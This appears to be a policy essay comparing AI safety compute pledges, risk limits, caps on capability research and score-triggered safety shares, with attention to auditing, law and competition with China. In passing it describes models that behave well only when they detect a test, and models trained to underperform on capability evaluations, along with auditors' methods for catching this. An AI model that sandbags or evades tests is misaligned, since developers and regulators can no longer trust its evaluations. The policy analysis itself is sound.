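A company can game a spending pledge by relabeling capability research as safety research, but it has to do so in records that an auditor may read later. A weak test used to meet an outcome commitment is harder to challenge, because even honest researchers disagree about what a good test would look like. Outcome tests can also fail in a way that spending audits can't, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can mislead its developer as well as the regulator.

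Anthropic faced mainly criticism when it withdrew its promise to pause, much as OpenAI did over its 20 percent pledge. California's SB 53 gives outcome commitments somewhat more legal support than spending pledges, because it requires a developer's framework to cover its thresholds and safeguards but not its research budget. People injured in an accident can also sue whether or not the company promised anything, whereas a broken spending pledge injures nobody directly.

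The share of research compute spent on safety doesn't show whether a company has responded well to danger or carried on as usual. Suppose a developer uses 50 units of compute for capability research and 5 for safety research, a safety share of 9 percent. A security alarm then makes it stop half of both. The share is still 9 percent, even though the company has made a drastic change. If it restarts all the safety work first, as OpenAI planned to do in August, the share rises to 17 percent, even though the company is doing no more safety research than before the alarm.

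If a developer takes the chips for a one-third safety share from capability research, the 1.8-month delay in Gan's model works out to about three days a month. A promise to pause until a model is safe doesn't limit the delay, so a company two months ahead of its rival could lose its lead in the third month. Managers therefore have a much stronger reason to abandon a pause than a spending pledge. But they can skip three days' worth of safety research every month, which is much less noticeable than resuming a suspended training run.

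### A constant share or a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project objects that holding capability research to a fixed percentage of compute slows progress at the wrong time. This objection applies to a fixed share for safety only if the chips for safety research are taken from capability research.

In Gan's 18-month period, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A rule that halved the speed of progress throughout would add 18 months, but only three of them would fall in that final stage. A risk limit could instead leave developers almost free at the beginning and slow them sharply near the end. Extra months near the end are worth more than earlier ones only if developers use the more capable models for alignment research and keep them under control while doing so.

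Gan concluded that safety research should get its largest share at the start, which appears to contradict the AI Futures Project's view. The two are compatible, since a developer could do more safety research early and slow down later. But Gan assumes that AI won't make safety research more productive, while the AI Futures Project expects it to help a lot. A government could also raise the required share as models improve, and the group recommends measuring capabilities so that regulators can adjust the minimum.

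A risk limit would also reward a company for using a safer training method, even one that needs ten times as much computing, because the method could earn it permission to continue. The company would gain nothing from that choice under a compute rule. A risk limit would also encourage companies to prepare for emergencies, for example by giving a named person the power to withdraw a misbehaving model.

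The group derived its figure of 1 percent a month from a rough calculation. It started from the same 18 months and 75 percent risk that Gan borrowed, and assumed that good regulation could reduce the risk to around 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent.

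The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly limit also allows more total risk the longer development takes. If regulation extended the period to 36 months and each company used its full allowance, the total risk would be about 66 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would require a limit of about 0.5 percent a month. A government would therefore have to cap the total risk or lower the monthly limit whenever development slowed down.

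An error by the assessors would have much the same effect. If they judged the risk to be 1 percent a month when it was 2 percent, every company would obey the law and the total risk over 18 months would again be about 66 percent. Under the group's proposal, several outside organisations would estimate each company's future risk, and the government would take a weighted average. Averaging would reduce the effect of one assessor's mistake, but it wouldn't help if all the assessors relied on tests that the models could recognise.

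Assessors with the necessary skill and independence are scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is among the closest existing examples of such an assessment. The AI Futures Project points out that METR gave no numerical estimates of risk, which a legal limit would need.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's reviewers. METR's critical reviews show that such ties don't rule out honest criticism, but the reviews don't give METR the power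 to stop a model.

A spending rule would also need auditors, and companies would put pressure on them too. But auditors could use records to settle a dispute over how many chips a project used, while a dispute over whether the risk is 1 or 2 percent may be impossible to settle before a disaster happens. Judging by METR's October review, assessors can't yet measure the risk of misalignment well enough for a numerical limit to work alone.

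### Using both

The best argument for a spending pledge is that it can fund the research that outcome commitments depend on. A developer can't keep a promise about risk until someone works out how to measure the risk. Companies have good reasons to fund research that helps them pass the next assessment, but less reason to fund work that might show in five years that the assessment was worthless. A protected share of the research budget would pay for such work without requiring anyone to predict the results.

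Spending on safety research can't substitute for a decision to hold back a dangerous model. An outcome commitment, such as a threshold or a safety case, requires a company to act on what its research has found, while a spending pledge doesn't. It also lets a company that finds a cheap solution save money, whereas a fixed share makes the company keep spending.

A developer could reasonably make both promises, since each covers a failure that the other allows. The spending share would pay for research and tests, and the outcome commitment would limit what the developer may train or release. Holmström and Milgrom's result also supports making both, because a company can neglect results if it is judged only on spending, or longer-term research if it is judged only on present risk. The spending requirement should be a modest minimum without a large reward attached, because a large reward would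 give the company more reason to relabel other work as safety research.

Anthropic has begun to combine different kinds of rules in its policy work. In its October roadmap, the company planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It had concluded that policies to stop the release of dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research.

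A spending pledge and an outcome commitment could conflict in an emergency. Experiments on a model that can break into other computers are dangerous even when their purpose is safety, so a company that has promised to contain the model may have to stop them. It would then struggle to spend its safety share on anything useful. A sensible pledge would let the company carry unused compute forward but set a deadline for using it, since OpenAI's promise showed how easily managers can delay providing the compute they promised.

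A developer could also link the two kinds of promise by raising safety's share of research compute when a model reaches a threshold, say from 10 percent to a third. Safety researchers would then get the most compute when the danger was greatest, which would address much of the AI Futures Project's complaint about timing. But if the company itself decided whether the model had reached the threshold, it would have another incentive to conclude that it hadn't.

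## Designs that would make a safety share enforceable

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI, meaning to control how quickly more capable models appear. The letter didn't explain how. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would involve, and warned that without better plans policymakers would adopt a flawed one.

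Three proposals that followed the letter would divide a developer's compute under rules that don't depend on how the company defines safety research or on its choice of timing. The AI Futures Project wants a minimum for safety research that companies must publish, Larsen and Dean want a cap on capability research, and a contributor to an online forum wants a safety share that applies once models reach a certain score.

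### A floor with compulsory publication

Under the AI Futures Project's design of August 2026, a frontier developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It would publish the results and code of its safety research. The 70 percent minimum would let companies keep earning revenue. Developers would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either could turn work for customers into capability research.

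These figures far exceed the scientists' call for one third. With 25 units for safety and 5 for capability, safety would get 83 percent of research compute. The developer in Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and would have to cut that share by more than 90 percent. The two floors leave only 5 percent for everything else, and that developer has 7 percent of its compute idle, so a regulator would also need to exclude idle chips from the total.

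Requiring companies to publish any research they count toward the safety share would avoid most of the arguments about what counts as safety research. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on compute to develop a better training method. If it kept the method secret, its advantage over rivals might earn it $300 million. If it had to publish, rivals would use the method too, and the company might earn only $60 million, less than it spent. It would therefore have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research. Outsiders could also read the published code and spot the worst abuses.

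This reasoning is incomplete when the floor is compulsory. The company has to spend the $100 million on published research, so it would compare the $60 million with what safety research would earn, which may be nothing. It could still prefer capability research, especially if it trailed its rivals and had little advantage to give away by publishing. A regulator would also need to set a deadline for publishing, because a method kept secret for six months gives its inventor a six-month advantage.

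The group would therefore start the floor at about 5 percent, in case companies spent all of the money on capability research. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would still be roughly $500 million every three months. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the floor produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise it to about 25 percent.

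Much of that adjustment would concern secrecy, because full publication could make the research less useful. A company that had to publish all its code would keep its best code out of the experiments. A team studying whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving model might then have to use an older model, and would learn less about the one the company runs.

The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which companies publish all results by default but may withhold some code, such as any that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions, which might also cover findings that would help attackers. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gains were published. They would therefore still have to judge what counts as a capability gain, but only in the material a company wanted to withhold.

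### A cap on capability research

Larsen and Dean would limit capability research instead of requiring safety research. Developers would begin making regular, audited disclosures of their compute use, then move compute out of capability research until it took no more than 15 to 20 percent of the total. In their illustration, capability research's share falls from 66 to 20 percent, counting the customer conversations that feed into training.

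In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. For example, a rule about which models a company may train does little good if the company can train others on chips that auditors never see. He also explains that a limit on training runs alone would be weak, because researchers would go on finding better methods and progress could jump when the next run began. A cap on all capability research would slow those discoveries too.

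Each disclosure would include the auditor's unresolved doubts and an estimate of the error. Larsen and Dean suggest putting the first disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them to financial reports or another channel where a false figure carries serious liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they might be held responsible for them.

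A company could still evade the cap by hiding chips, mislabelling work or getting another firm to do it. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent.

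The main attraction of a cap is that nobody has to define safety research precisely. Auditors can count every doubtful project as capability research, whereas a floor rewards a company for calling such projects safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take this approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would mostly ignore activities that need little compute. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does.

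Westover and Sheffield don't go that far, because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety and products. Their definition exempts narrow safety work and narrow product development, so companies would have a reason to classify capability projects as exempt. They would consider dropping the exemptions if these proved too hard to police. The rule would then be very simple, but safety research would have to share the 15 percent with capability research, and a company short of research compute might cut safety first.

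Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They assume that companies are ready to apply the cap within weeks of the proposal and keep to it. The estimate also depends on how much progress slows when researchers have fewer chips. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute would lengthen an 18-month period by about nine months if total compute kept doubling every six months, and by about 19 months if it stopped growing.

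Larsen and Dean say a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement.

Some researchers would restrict which models a company may use for its research, rather than how many chips, for instance by requiring models to be at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect in the long run. Hubinger, whose idea inspired the publication floor, now prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute around, though such a block would put no extra chips into safety research.

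### A share triggered by a capability score

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as models improve further. ptd is the name the author uses on the forum LessWrong. The index combines results from many tests into one score. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

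ptd bases the 25 percent on nuclear power, citing evidence that safety measures often make up at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost and taking the midpoint. The 205 appears to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and that from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169.

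ptd then assumes that every five points double the danger, because five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete. Going from the Binance figure to the Chernobyl figure takes between 6.9 and 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those to 169 gives 203 to 208.

The nuclear comparison is weak support for 25 percent. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays largely for equipment that engineers know how to build, such as backup cooling and thick containment walls. Much AI safety research is meant to find out what the equivalent would be. The nuclear percentage also results from safety rules that don't themselves set a percentage. Regulators require a plant to withstand certain accidents, and the cost depends on how designers meet that requirement. If engineers found a cheaper way to meet the same standard, the percentage would fall without making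 the plant less safe.

At most, the comparison probably supports spending on safeguards for models already in use. OpenAI's monitoring system is more like a containment wall than like an experiment on how models reason.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If danger doubled every three points, the same calculation would put the trigger at 190 to 193, and if it doubled every ten points, at 238 to 248. The ability to complete longer tasks doesn't measure damage, and one nuclear accident and one hack are little evidence on which to base a scale. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified.

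The trigger would also come late on ptd's own assumption, under which a model that scored 205 would be about 70 times as dangerous as Fable 5.2. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that AI will outperform top human experts at almost everything at around 210 points, one doubling later. ptd concedes that asking for 25 percent at that stage "seems like a bad joke" compared with the plans for compute caps, but thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

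A score has one advantage over a threshold that a company assesses for itself, which is that an outside organisation calculates it. The regulator would still have to say how sure it must be that a model has reached the cutoff. Epoch AI's latest method gives a range for each model, and a 72 percent chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A company whose model scored 205, give or take a few points, could argue that the model hadn't reached the cutoff.

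The regulator would also need scores for models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable. Companies might train these to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

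IFP, an American think tank, proposes a looser version of the same idea. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would write guidelines in advance, including one on how to divide resources between capability research and safety techniques, but IFP does not specify the split itself. It also opposes legally requiring companies to publish compute figures, preferring voluntary disclosure, which would make any share harder to check.

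### More safety research, or only less capability research

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates *safety progress*, which is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, from *capability restraint*, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. The proposals differ most in how much of each they would guarantee:

| Rule | Least compute for safety research | Most compute for capability research |
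|---|---|---|
| Floors of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | 25% | 5% |
| Cap of 15% on capability research | None | 15% |
| 25% for safety once a model scores 205 | None before, 25% after | No limit before, 75% after |

A cap limits capability research but does not require more safety research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the company moves 46 units of compute out of capability research, giving 32 to customers, 7 to filters against misuse, and 7 to research with little effect on capability. Under the same cap, it could give all 46 to customers and do no more safety research than before. A company interested mainly in revenue would probably do this, because customers would pay for the extra service.

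Safety's share of research compute would rise anyway, to 21 percent if capability research fell to 15 units. Safety researchers would still benefit from more time before the next generation of models.

ptd's trigger has the opposite weakness. A company could take the whole 25 percent from customers, which, as Gan points out, leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Safety research would grow several times over, but it would have to keep up with capability research running at full speed. The publication floor avoids this only because it comes with a customer floor. Without the 70 percent for customers, a company could put 25 percent into safety and the other 75 percent into capability research.

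A cap and a modest floor would work well together. If capability research may use no more than 15 percent of compute, a 7.5 percent floor for safety is enough to give safety a third of research compute. For the company in the illustration, this would nearly double safety research and leave more than three quarters of its compute for customers and other uses. Without a cap, the same company would have to spend between 23 and 32 percent of its compute on safety to reach one third. Auditors would have to decide what counted toward the 7.5 percent, but they could rely on publication to do so, and a mistake would involve far fewer chips than under a 25 percent floor.

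### Legal authority

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down. It accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require a new law.

The president might be able to act under an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned this wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. His history suggests that presidents can stretch the act a long way, but mostly to increase production. Using it to make companies do less research would be new, and courts might not allow it. In 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977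 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs.

The administration has other ways to put pressure on developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes an unpublished framework under which the government in effect licenses new models. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that an earlier executive order on AI relied on broad presidential discretion and tried to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court.

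Officials could presumably add a safety share to their informal conditions for approving a model. But under an unpublished framework, a company couldn't tell whether its rivals faced the same share, and the next administration could drop the condition without telling anyone.

If compulsory publication discloses trade secrets, the government may owe companies compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto lost its claim over data it had submitted when it already knew the disclosure rules. A publication floor would therefore be easier to defend in court if it covered only research that companies began after the rule took effect.

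A federal statute would settle most questions about authority. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. IFP's account of the bill mentions no minimum for safety research, but Congress could add one to a bill like this.

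Enacting a rule in time may be harder than drafting it. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nothing slows it down. He expects the federal government to act soon enough only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He therefore recommends persuading the companies directly, or seeking a law or executive order in California.

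A California law could apply to several of the leading developers, though Congress could override it. Companies could adopt a share voluntarily more quickly, but they could also abandon the commitment.

The government could also pay for some of the research. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to sign contracts with developers that could include subsidised compute for their safety teams. In such a contract, the company can agree to an amount, a date and a right to inspect. Congress would have to provide the money, probably a lot of it. IFP's proposed budget for the whole centre is $84 million a year, about a sixth of what a 5 percent floor would cost Anthropic in one quarter.

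### Foreign rivals

A share that binds only American companies could help Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. If Larsen and Dean's cap delayed American developers by a year without delaying Chinese ones, the Chinese developers would move ahead.

The group thinks a cap would probably slow Chinese developers too, because much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered. It estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Catching up should take somewhat longer under a cap, because American development would continue slowly. If China came close, the government could lift the cap, and companies could quickly move chips from customers back to research.

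Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is in chips, and that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. At that ratio, American developers that used 15 percent of their compute for capability research would have about twice as much for it as Chinese developers that used 66 percent (135 units compared with 66, if China has 100 in total).

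This comparison treats each country as a single project. If five American companies divided the 135 units equally, each would have 27, while the Chinese government could pool its country's chips and put all 66 units into one effort. Parrack discusses this objection and the risk that American controls on chip exports might fail. Bogaart and colleagues' figures also imply a smaller American advantage, since about 72 percent of the compute installed worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and 10 percent to China. With about seven times as much compute, American developers would still have more in total for capability research, but by a much smaller margin.

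Chinese developers could also read any published research, which complicates the comparison. This is mostly an advantage where the research makes their models safer, but any capability gains in it would help them catch up. That is one reason the AI Futures Project would require American companies to publish only their safety research unless China agreed to similar openness.

### Wasted spending

A 25 percent floor would waste compute if a developer's safety teams could use only 10 percent well, and customers would lose services they would have paid for. Starting at 5 percent would limit the waste. Publication should also reduce duplication, because one company's researchers could read what another's had tried. ptd's version would give companies time to recruit, since they could see their scores approaching 205 and build up to the full share.

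A cap wastes less, because a company can use the freed chips to serve paying customers, but it delays progress. IFP warns that governments shouldn't slow AI down lightly, since more capable AI could bring faster economic growth and cures for diseases. It adds that a limit on the riskiest automated research might still allow much faster progress than today's, and that wider use of existing models would also bring benefits.

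The AI Futures Project recommends a trial of a safety floor between 5 and 20 percent before anyone relies on one. The trial would show how much compute safety teams can use well, how often researchers ask auditors for exceptions, and whether the published work helps anyone outside the company. Developers could start a trial without a new law.
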